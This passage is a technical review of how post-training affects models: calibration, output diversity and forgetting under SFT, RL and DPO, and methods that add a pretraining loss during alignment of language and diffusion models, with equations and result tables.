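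A reward for correct answers instead favours certainty. If the preferred answer is right 60% of the time and the alternative 40%, a model that gives the two answers at those same rates is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. A model that always gives the preferred answer is right in 60%. SFT on answers selected for high reward would also favour certainty, so the cause is the new target, not necessarily the loss formula.

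In the best-known measurement, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions was 0.7 percentage points after pretraining and 7.4 points after post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration on free-form answers. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not.

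One of their comparisons covers models built from Mistral-7B at different stages of alignment. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. The mismatch argument predicts this pattern, since calibration suffered most at the stage that changed the loss. But DPO also changed the target and the training data, so the comparison cannot show that the new loss caused the miscalibration.

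The pretraining loss does not guarantee calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models become miscalibrated when they reason at length before answering. Their theory predicts this, because a model often cannot estimate how likely it is to reach a given answer until it has done the reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found a gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in every base model it tested on mathematics, mostly due to overconfidence. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then increased it.

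Part of the miscalibration may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in this format, so they could not tell whether the models were miscalibrated in general or only when acting as an assistant. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. The weights are identical in both cases, so comparing a base model with a chat model partly measures the effect of the chat format.

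*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also blames how developers score answers. Most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points more on average than admitting ignorance. A different scoring rule could change this incentive without changing the loss formula.

Post-training can also make answers depend more on the wording of a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions and found that the chat version's answers varied more with the wording. The base version was already well calibrated on single paraphrases.

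### Loss of diversity

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used summarisation and instruction-following tasks to compare SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes the loss. RLHF generalised better than SFT to prompts unlike the training data, but its answers to the same prompt were much less varied.

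West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, looked for tasks on which this loss of variety matters. Aligned models asked for a random number chose 7 too often. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses, the aligned models' moves became almost fully predictable in some situations. Their poems were more pleasant to read than those of base models, but less original. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

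These comparisons don't show which part of alignment removed the variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined each stage separately, using the published intermediate versions of Olmo 3, an open family of language models. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo 3's Think models learned to reason step by step from the outputs of two other models. The Instruct models learned to answer directly from a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

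| Change in diversity (% of the base model's) | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the diversity was lost during SFT, which uses the same loss function as pretraining. DPO removed 4% of the base model's diversity in one series and 23% in the other, so its loss function does not determine how much diversity is lost either. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training data. The Instruct series started from the Think model after SFT, and its broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. RL-Zero kept the most diversity without using the pretraining loss, but it also changed the model less. Its stories beat the base model's in about half of comparisons, while those from Think and Instruct won more than 97% of the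 time.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the fall in diversity remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The answers also became more alike in meaning while using a wide vocabulary, so counting different words would have missed the loss.

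### Annotators' taste for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace lost diversity to the people who rate the answers. They argue that people tend to prefer familiar text, so the reward contains a bonus for answers that the base model already considers likely:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal aligned model gives

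π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Without the bonus, two equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the base model. With the bonus, at α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the exponent on the base model's probabilities is 7. If the base model gave the answers 60% and 40%, the aligned model gives them 94% and 6%. This loss of diversity follows from the reward and would occur with any training objective that reached the same optimum.

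Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers. They selected pairs that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability was also rated more helpful. It tended to be, and they estimated α at about 0.6. But a base model may assign one of two equally correct answers a higher probability because it is clearer, and the raters' choice would then reflect more than a preference for familiar text.

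Zhang and colleagues also found that a different prompt can recover much of the lost variety. Instead of asking for one joke, a user can ask for five jokes and the probability of each. In creative writing, this kind of prompt raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at generation time alone cannot repair the loss, but they tested turning off the model's written reasoning, not asking for several answers with probabilities.

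Raters' taste cannot explain all of the loss of diversity. Think lost the most diversity during SFT, which trained it on other models' answers and used no preference pairs. Raters' bias could still have affected this stage indirectly if those other models had been aligned with human ratings.

### Reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that SFT made a model forget more than GRPO did, even though SFT keeps the pretraining loss and GRPO departs from it. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small aligned model, to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. Some copies were trained with SFT and others with GRPO, which used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They then measured what each model had forgotten on six unrelated benchmarks.

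Because a model can forget less simply by training less, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, the old abilities stayed almost unchanged as the new one improved. SFT weakened them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses elsewhere. A robot-control model showed a similar difference when it was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

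Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, obtained a similar result with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained the models on IFEval, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) or Countdown (a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target). They took the SFT answers from a larger Llama model and kept only the correct ones. In the table, "gain" is the rise in accuracy on the trained task in percentage points, and "drop" is the average fall on the other tasks. REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method.

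| Model and trained task | SFT, gain / drop | REINFORCE, gain / drop | GRPO, gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
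| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

After SFT on the Countdown puzzle, the Llama model's score on the other tasks fell by 36.4 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, improved its Countdown performance far more without lowering its scores on the other tasks. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT but was 42.0% after GRPO.

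### Training on the model's own answers

Both teams trace the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the current model generates during training. SFT usually trains on text from another source. In *RL's Razor*, the SFT solutions came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which SFT doesn't do, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two factors separately on the chemistry questions.

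| | Only correct answers | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

The two methods that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting, while SimPO, a pairwise loss similar to DPO, caused about as much as SFT. Whether the answers came from the model therefore mattered much more than whether training included wrong ones. 1–0 Reinforce is especially useful for this comparison because it applies the same loss formula as ordinary SFT to the current model's own correct answers, yet its result was close to GRPO's.

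Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with different experiments. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. SFT on correct answers that the model had generated before training began still caused a great deal of forgetting. When the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the trained task. So the pretraining loss can preserve old abilities if the training answers stay close to what the current model would write.

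This seems to conflict with the usual view that SFT, which minimises a mode-covering forward KL, should preserve more of a model's behaviours than reinforcement learning, which minimises a mode-seeking reverse KL. Chen and colleagues simulated both with bell curves, using a target with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single curve, it did forget less with the forward KL. Its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64, compared with 0.70 with the reverse KL.

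The result changed when the model had two peaks. Minimising the reverse KL moved the spare peak towards the new task and left the old peak largely unchanged. Minimising the forward KL took probability from the old peak, and the overlap fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues think a language model resembles the two-peaked model because it already has many behaviours. When they moved the new task further away in the simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting.

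### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best candidate was the forward KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task. They studied it in a small network that first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned the network to answer with any even digit when shown an even one and any odd digit when shown an odd one, and used the clothing pictures to measure forgetting.

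Many solutions to this task are equally correct. For example, given a picture of a 4, the original network might assign a probability of 30% to "4", 15% to "8", 5% to "0" and 50% to odd digits. The closest correct solution removes the odd digits and rescales the rest to 60%, 30% and 10%. Its KL divergence from the original is log 2, or 0.69. Always answering "0" is also correct, but has a divergence of log 20, or 3.0. SFT labels can train the network toward the more distant solution, whereas policy-gradient training reweights answers that the network already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, a policy gradient converges to the closest correct solution, under conditions that real neural networks do not strictly meet.

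In the small network, a quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the quadratic function explained 71%. The researchers then calculated the closest correct labels for the digit task, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on data from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that method's trade-off. These experiments are strong evidence that SFT causes forgetting because of the distribution it learns, not because of its loss formula.

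Later results suggest that KL divergence is a useful but incomplete guide to forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two across their models, methods and datasets. One small Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks at a divergence of 3.0, but only 6.2 points at a divergence of 47.8 in another run on a different task. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, though each figure came from only six models. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reported results closer to the original claim. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, models that had moved further from their starting point scored lower for safety and helpfulness, though larger models lost less.

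### Objections from 2026

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests understated how much reinforcement learning causes models to forget, because they used a narrow range of tasks or old datasets that models might have seen in pretraining. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent tasks one after another. Reinforcement learning caused clear forgetting, but less than SFT did. The model's average score on a set of other benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO, to 51.8 and 50.9 with two other reinforcement learning methods, and to 44.9 with SFT.

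Luo and colleagues also object to measuring the KL divergence on the new task. A model can stay close to its old behaviour there and still change on older tasks. They prove a bound that uses prompts from an older task instead:

change in average reward ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token. With B = 1, H = 100 and D = 0.0002, the average reward on the older task can change by at most 0.1. The usual KL penalty does not guarantee this limit, because it covers only prompts from the current task. The team's own method limits changes to the weights that had moved most in earlier training. It raised the benchmark average to 64.3, above the original model's score, so learning new tasks did not require losing old abilities.

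*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) identifies a drawback of on-policy data. As the model changes, so do the answers it generates and the problems it can learn from. When its answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, their advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. The model can therefore stop learning from a problem and later lose the ability to solve it.

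To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from GRPO runs on logic puzzles, mathematics and programming. They then trained two fresh copies of the original model on these answers with the SFT loss, one in the order in which reinforcement learning had produced the answers and the other in shuffled order. They measured forgetting on each problem as the gap between the best success rate a model had reached and its final rate. If a model's success rate on one problem rose from 20% to 80% and then fell to 50%, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

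The original order caused more forgetting than the shuffled order in all six combinations of task and model. For one Llama model trained on programming, the average gap was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. The model solved 71.2% of problems at least once in 64 attempts in the original order and 77.6% after shuffling. Loss and data were identical, so the order alone caused the difference. Mixing in earlier successful answers also reduced forgetting. Shen and colleagues tracked only problems of the kind the model was training on, so their results do not contradict the finding that SFT on other people's text does more damage to unrelated abilities.

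Theoretical work also traces forgetting to the training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model with one old and one new behaviour. If the SFT data contain only the new behaviour, the best fit gives the old one zero probability, but if 10% of the data show the old behaviour, the model keeps it at 10%. Reinforcement learning preserves the old behaviour in this analysis, but its target explicitly includes that behaviour, so the comparison with SFT changes both the target and the direction of the KL divergence. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple classifier to show that even correct examples can cause forgetting, because the model also learns their style, which can disturb earlier predictions.

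### Loss, data, reward and amount of training

Most comparisons of a base model with its aligned version cannot separate the effects of the different parts of post-training. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned Llama models at forecasting. Meta's training combined instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, safety filtering and work on the answer format. Meta did not release the intermediate versions, so the paper attributes its result to post-training as a whole. The base models also did not reliably follow chat instructions, so the paper tested both kinds of model by having them continue a series of numbers instead.

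Comparisons of forgetting can also mislead when one method has trained the model further than another. Chen and colleagues' SFT models gained more on IFEval than their GRPO models did, so they may have forgotten more partly because they had learned more. This is a harder explanation to apply to Countdown and the Llama results on MMLU, where GRPO gained more and still forgot less. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Shenfeld and colleagues compared many settings, which is more convincing on this point than comparing a single run per method.

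These findings apply only in part to preference alignment because both teams rewarded answers that a program could check, such as the solution to a puzzle. A learned model of human preference is more open to reward hacking. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a preference model chose among answers that the language model had recently generated, and this on-policy data did not prevent the alignment tax.

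To isolate the effect of the loss function, researchers would have to change only the loss function and keep the answers, the reward and the amount of training the same. In the closest comparison, which tested GRPO, 1–0 Reinforce, SFT and SimPO, changing the loss function had little effect on forgetting as long as the source of the answers stayed the same. However, the comparison covered only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model.

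## Experiments that keep the pretraining objective during alignment

If models get worse because alignment drops the pretraining loss, keeping that loss should protect them. Researchers have tried adding it to reinforcement learning, holding the model close to its pretrained state, and building preferences into pretraining itself. The pretraining loss has to be calculated on some text or images, so adding it usually adds training data too. In many of these experiments, either the loss or the extra data could explain an improvement.

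### Pretraining text in reinforcement learning

OpenAI ran the best-known early test in 2022, while developing InstructGPT. PPO had lowered GPT-3's scores on several older benchmarks, so the researchers mixed pretraining text into the PPO updates and called the result PPO-ptx. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the combined objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β · log(π_θ(y | x)/π_SFT(y | x))] + γ · E[log π_θ(z)]

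The first average is over the model's answers y to customers' prompts x, and the reference is the model after SFT. The second average, over texts z drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, is the ordinary pretraining objective. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining texts for every generated answer.

The table shows scores for models with 175 billion weights when the prompt included a few worked examples. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some counting and arithmetic.

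| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO-ptx recovered everything PPO had lost on HellaSwag and SQuADv2, and about three quarters of what it had lost on DROP and translation. Raters liked its answers about as much as PPO's. The recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no worked examples, with GPT-3 scoring 27.5 on DROP, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. A model trained with SFT alone scored 15.8, so a drop of this size can occur even when the training objective stays the same.

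OpenAI also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining text. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they removed that text, used the original GPT-3 as the reference model and raised β in steps to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With pretraining text, any γ of at least 20 reversed the losses on both benchmarks and lowered the reward only slightly. When training ran twice as long, however, both scores again fell slightly below GPT-3's.

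The researchers concluded that the pretraining data were critical. This is plausible because PPO's gradient already has the same log-likelihood form as pretraining's. PPO-ptx adds texts whose log-likelihood always has a positive weight, and these cover far more subjects than customers' prompts do. The KL penalty only limits changes in how the model answers those prompts. But PPO-ptx and the KL penalty also differ in the direction of the KL divergence, which could also explain the result. A penalty for diverging from GPT-3 on pretraining text would have distinguished between these explanations, but OpenAI did not report one.

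Results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, also suggest that the pretraining data itself matters. In one version of the test, the smallest PPO model gave truthful answers 55% of the time. Adding pretraining text to its training lowered this to 30%, about the same as GPT-3's 31%. The largest model fell only from 76% to 71%. Pretraining text evidently restored some of GPT-3's faults along with its abilities, at least in the small model.

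### A log-likelihood term in DPO

DPO allows a version of this test that needs no new data. Developers can add the pretraining loss on the preferred answer:

L = L_DPO − α · log π_θ(y_w | x)

The DPO loss alone depends only on the margin between the two answers, so both can become less likely. A model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 20% and the rejected one 10% has the same DPO loss as a model that gives them 2% and 1%. The extra term adds 1.6α to the first model's loss and 3.9α to the second's, so the combined loss is lower for the first.

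The extra term also shifts each update toward the winner. Ordinary DPO gives the gradients of the winner and the loser the same weight, k, which starts at β/2 and shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. The extra term raises the winner's weight to k + α. For example, when ‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9 and g_w·g_l = 5, ordinary DPO makes both answers less likely. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.02, the weights start at 0.07 for the winner and 0.05 for the loser. For a step of unit size, the winner's log-likelihood then changes by 0.07 × 4 − 0.05 × 5 = +0.03, and the loser's by 0.07 × 5 − 0.05 × 9 = −0.10.

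This balance disappears as k falls. Once k reaches 0.01, the same gradients would raise the preferred answer's log-likelihood by 0.07 and the rejected answer's by 0.06. Late in training, the method therefore becomes SFT on the preferred answers, and it can make a rejected answer more likely if the two answers are similar.

The preferred answers were already in the data, so any benefit must come from the change to the loss. But such a benefit doesn't show that the pretraining loss is special. Chen and colleagues rebalance the two gradients by adjusting their weights directly, and for images, Fu and colleagues' safeguard shrinks the loser's weight instead of adding anything for the winner. Using the log-likelihood term also means assuming that the preferred examples are worth imitating. SFT on Pick-a-Pic winners usually made SDXL worse, so a large α would be risky there.

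### The denoising loss as an anchor

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test on diffusion models, using video, in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*. They argue that reward hacking in these models comes from where developers calculate the KL penalty. The usual penalty compares the aligned model with the reference model on noisy samples from the aligned model. As training pushes the aligned model towards high rewards, those samples drift into regions where the reference model has had little training and its predictions are unreliable.

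In one run, the researchers trained a video model with Flow-GRPO and an unusually strong KL penalty of β = 0.1. The measured KL divergence levelled off about halfway through, but the videos still developed unrealistic noise textures later.

Their method, data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), drops the reference model and adds the pretraining loss on a fixed dataset. At each denoising step it minimises

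L = ‖ε_θ(x̃_t, t) − ε‖² − A · log p_θ(x_{t−Δt} | x_t)

Here x̃_t is a video from the dataset with noise ε added, x_t comes from one of the model's own denoising runs, and A is the advantage divided by β. The second term is the step likelihood used in DDPO and Flow-GRPO. DDRL therefore keeps the term that Xue and colleagues blame for slow training and adds the pretraining loss.

Ye and colleagues prove that a version of this objective has the right optimum, the data distribution multiplied by exp(r/β). The proof requires passing the reward through the function −exp(−u), where u is the reward minus a constant, divided by β. The training code omits that step to keep reward scales comparable with other methods. Without it, and before any scaling of rewards within a group, the best model is

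π(x) = p_data(x) / (μ − r(x)/β)

where μ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the kind of optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues found for a forward KL penalty, not the one the theorem promises. The theorem thus describes a cleaner method than the one the researchers trained, though this doesn't affect their measurements.

The experiments started from two versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 video model, with 2 billion and 14 billion weights, and used about a million GPU hours. The regularising videos came from the high-quality collection used for the models' earlier SFT, and each run used at most 8,000 of them. The rewards were VideoAlign, which averages scores for visual quality, motion and match with the prompt, and VBench, which averages five other measures. The comparison methods were Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which is similar but has no KL penalty.

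Fifteen people then compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had made them, and cast about 9,600 votes. The table shows the results for text-to-video generation with VideoAlign as the reward. The vote gap is the percentage of comparisons a method won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost.

| Method | Reward, small model | Vote gap, small model | Reward, large model | Vote gap, large model |
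|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.408 | −22.9 | 0.359 | −8.4 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 | 0.494 | −4.9 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | −6.7 | 0.476 | −6.7 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | 0 | 0.555 | 0 |

DanceGRPO earned the highest reward on the small model, but voters preferred DDRL. This may be because DanceGRPO raised the reward's scores for motion and visual quality but lowered the score for matching the prompt from 1.69 to 1.50. DDRL raised all three.

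DDRL won all 24 comparisons across models, rewards and prompt types, by 3.1 to 22.9 points. If the votes were spread evenly and about half were ties, chance alone would produce errors of roughly 3.5 points in each comparison. The smallest gaps therefore mean little individually, but the consistent direction is persuasive. However, half the voters were authors of the paper, who might have recognised their own method's videos.

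These results don't show whether the loss or the videos caused the difference. DDRL trained on real, high-quality footage that the other methods never used during reinforcement learning, and the main comparison doesn't include a run that only continued SFT on the same footage. However, the models had already trained on this collection, so the footage contained little that was new to them.

A smaller experiment on images replaced the real data with pictures that the unaligned model had generated. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render legible text and calculated the pretraining loss on these pictures. They then compared versions with similar text accuracy.

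| Method | OCR accuracy | PickScore (rescaled) | ImageReward | Vote gap to DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.865 | 1.13 | not reported |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.837 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 0.855 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.865 | 1.14 | 0 |

DDRL kept the original model's scores on PickScore and ImageReward, while the other methods tended to simplify the scene around a large caption. New information from outside data cannot explain this, because the pictures came from the model itself. The loss formula is not an obvious explanation either. If a model's noise predictions are consistent with the pictures it generates, then on those pictures, once noised, the true noise averages out to the reference model's prediction. It follows that

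E‖ε_θ − ε‖² = E‖ε_θ − ε_ref‖² + constant

The right-hand side is close to Flow-GRPO's KL penalty, which is also a weighted squared difference between the two models' predictions. The main difference is that DDRL evaluates this squared difference on the original model's pictures, while Flow-GRPO uses the aligned model's. That supports Ye and colleagues' diagnosis, but it means the choice of samples matters more than the return to the pretraining formula. Guidance complicates the argument slightly, because the researchers used it to generate the regularising pictures, so DDRL may also have learned to imitate some of its effects.

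When the denoising loss of an aligned video model had risen by more than 10%, its videos usually showed reward hacking. This figure is a rule of thumb for these models, since some rise is expected whenever a model moves towards a new target. The researchers also applied DDRL to a pretrained model that had skipped SFT. It reached similar rewards to a model that had first gone through 20,000 SFT steps, and its denoising loss was 0.119, compared with 0.121 for the other model. Adding the pretraining loss to reinforcement learning can apparently replace a separate SFT stage, although generating videos still took the most compute in both cases.

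*SHIFT* (2026), a method for improving motion in video models, goes further and uses log-likelihood for both parts of its objective. It weights the model's own videos by exp(A/β) and real videos by one. The derivation starts from the forward KL divergence to a reward-tilted data distribution, which would require weighting the real videos by their rewards. Because the final objective weights them equally instead, they pull the model towards the data as a whole, including videos that score badly.

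### Staying close to the pretrained model

A KL penalty is meant to preserve the pretrained model without using the pretraining loss or its data. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the penalty protects quality but slows learning, and that it is unnecessary for most generated images. This suggests that departing from pretraining isn't harmful in itself.

Their method applies the penalty only to images with suspicious rewards. It ranks the images in a batch by the training reward and by two other scoring models, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, and calculates

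U = (share of the batch the image beats on the training reward) − (average share it beats on the other scores)

An image that scores higher than 90% of the batch on legible text but only 30% on aesthetics and 40% on ImageReward has U = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, where 0.35 is the mean of the two lower values. Only the roughly 10% of images with the highest U receive the penalty.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the two have drifted too far apart, or after a set number of steps. This considerably weakens the constraint to stay close to the pretrained model. With an ordinary penalty on every image, the optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). If the model were trained to this optimum, and then to the next one after a reset, the result would be proportional to π_ref · exp(2r/β). Each reset would therefore weaken the effective penalty towards the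 original model, and after ten rounds the effective β would be a tenth of its nominal value.

GARDO's third component encourages variety. If an image has a positive advantage, GARDO multiplies that advantage by the image's distance to the most similar image in the group, measured by an image-recognition network. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. HPSv3 is a recent version of the Human Preference Score, and diversity is the average difference between images for the same prompt.

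| Training | GenEval | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Penalty on all images | 0.81 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Selective penalty with resets | 0.95 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The ordinary penalty gave the best HPSv3 score, but GenEval reached only 0.81. With the selective penalty and resets, the model learned as much as it did without a penalty, with less damage. Full GARDO scored higher still on quality, although its HPSv3 score remained below the original model's. Its ImageReward result is weaker evidence, because the method used ImageReward to help choose which images to penalise.

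The strict penalty also limited what the model could learn. He et al. trained the model to draw between one and nine objects and then asked it for ten. The success rate was 1% for the original model, 28% for ordinary GRPO without a penalty, 9% for GRPO with a penalty (β = 0.04), and 38% for GARDO. The model evidently had to move away from its pretrained state to gain this ability. GARDO's advantage comes from the additional scoring models, the resets and the bonus for variety, not from the pretraining loss or its data. The published table doesn't separate the effect of the resets from that of the selective penalty.

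In the table, the ordinary penalty looks good partly because that run had reached a lower reward. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, raise this point about KL penalties in general. They train diffusion models with PPO and a value model that evaluates noisy images directly. They observed that a penalty slowed reward growth, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking at similar rewards. On this view, the penalty mostly delays reward hacking, and stopping training early could have the same effect.

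Liang and colleagues report no numbers for that observation, and it conflicts with the measurements of Liu and colleagues, whose two Flow-GRPO models reached the same GenEval score, but the one trained with the penalty produced much better images. Whether a penalty helps may depend on how far training moves the model from the reference model to reach a given reward. The optimum under a KL penalty is closer to the reference model than any other model with the same average reward. A penalty can therefore help at equal reward only if training without one moves the model further than necessary. An algorithm that already keeps the model close to the reference would gain little from a penalty and would take longer to train.

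If the reward favours bad images, even the closest model will produce them. Liang and colleagues describe how training on GenEval produced images with the right objects but simplified or missing backgrounds. Adding HPS to the reward restored richer scenes and delayed the problem, but shortcuts could still dominate if training continued long enough. The improvement came from a more complete reward, with no change to the pretraining loss or its data.

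### Preferences during pretraining

Developers can also build preferences into pretraining, instead of adding the pretraining loss to alignment. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small language models from scratch, each with 124 million weights and about 3.3 billion tokens of text, on three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as names and email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide.

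In each task, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text. The scorers were a classifier for toxic comments, a detector for personal data and a program that checks code style, and they stood in for the "human preferences" of the title. The team compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that use these scores.

| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | Unwanted output | General ability |
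|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Keeps it, labelled as bad | Lowest on two tasks, second lowest on code style | Close to ordinary pretraining on language, weaker on code |
| Filtering | Discards whole documents | Lowest or second lowest on every task | Largest loss on personal data and code style |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of its tokens | Much lower for toxicity, slightly lower elsewhere | Varies widely by task |
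| Reward-weighted regression | Imitates it with less weight | Slightly lower | Clear loss |
| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, with an estimated baseline | Slightly lower | Clear loss |

Conditional training inserts one of two markers before every sentence or line. If the score is above a threshold, the marker means "good", and otherwise it means "bad". The model then trains on the marked text with the ordinary next-token loss. To generate text, the developer starts with the "good" marker. By Bayes' rule, the model has learned to sample from

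p(text | good) ∝ p(text) · p(good | text)

This has the same structure as the optimum of KL-penalised alignment, with the probability of a "good" label in place of exp(r/β). Suppose 2% of the sentences that could follow a passage are offensive. Ordinary pretraining teaches the model to write one about 2% of the time. A conditionally trained model learns the same frequency but associates offensive sentences with the "bad" marker. It can still learn grammar and facts from these sentences, whereas filtering removes them along with the rest of the document.

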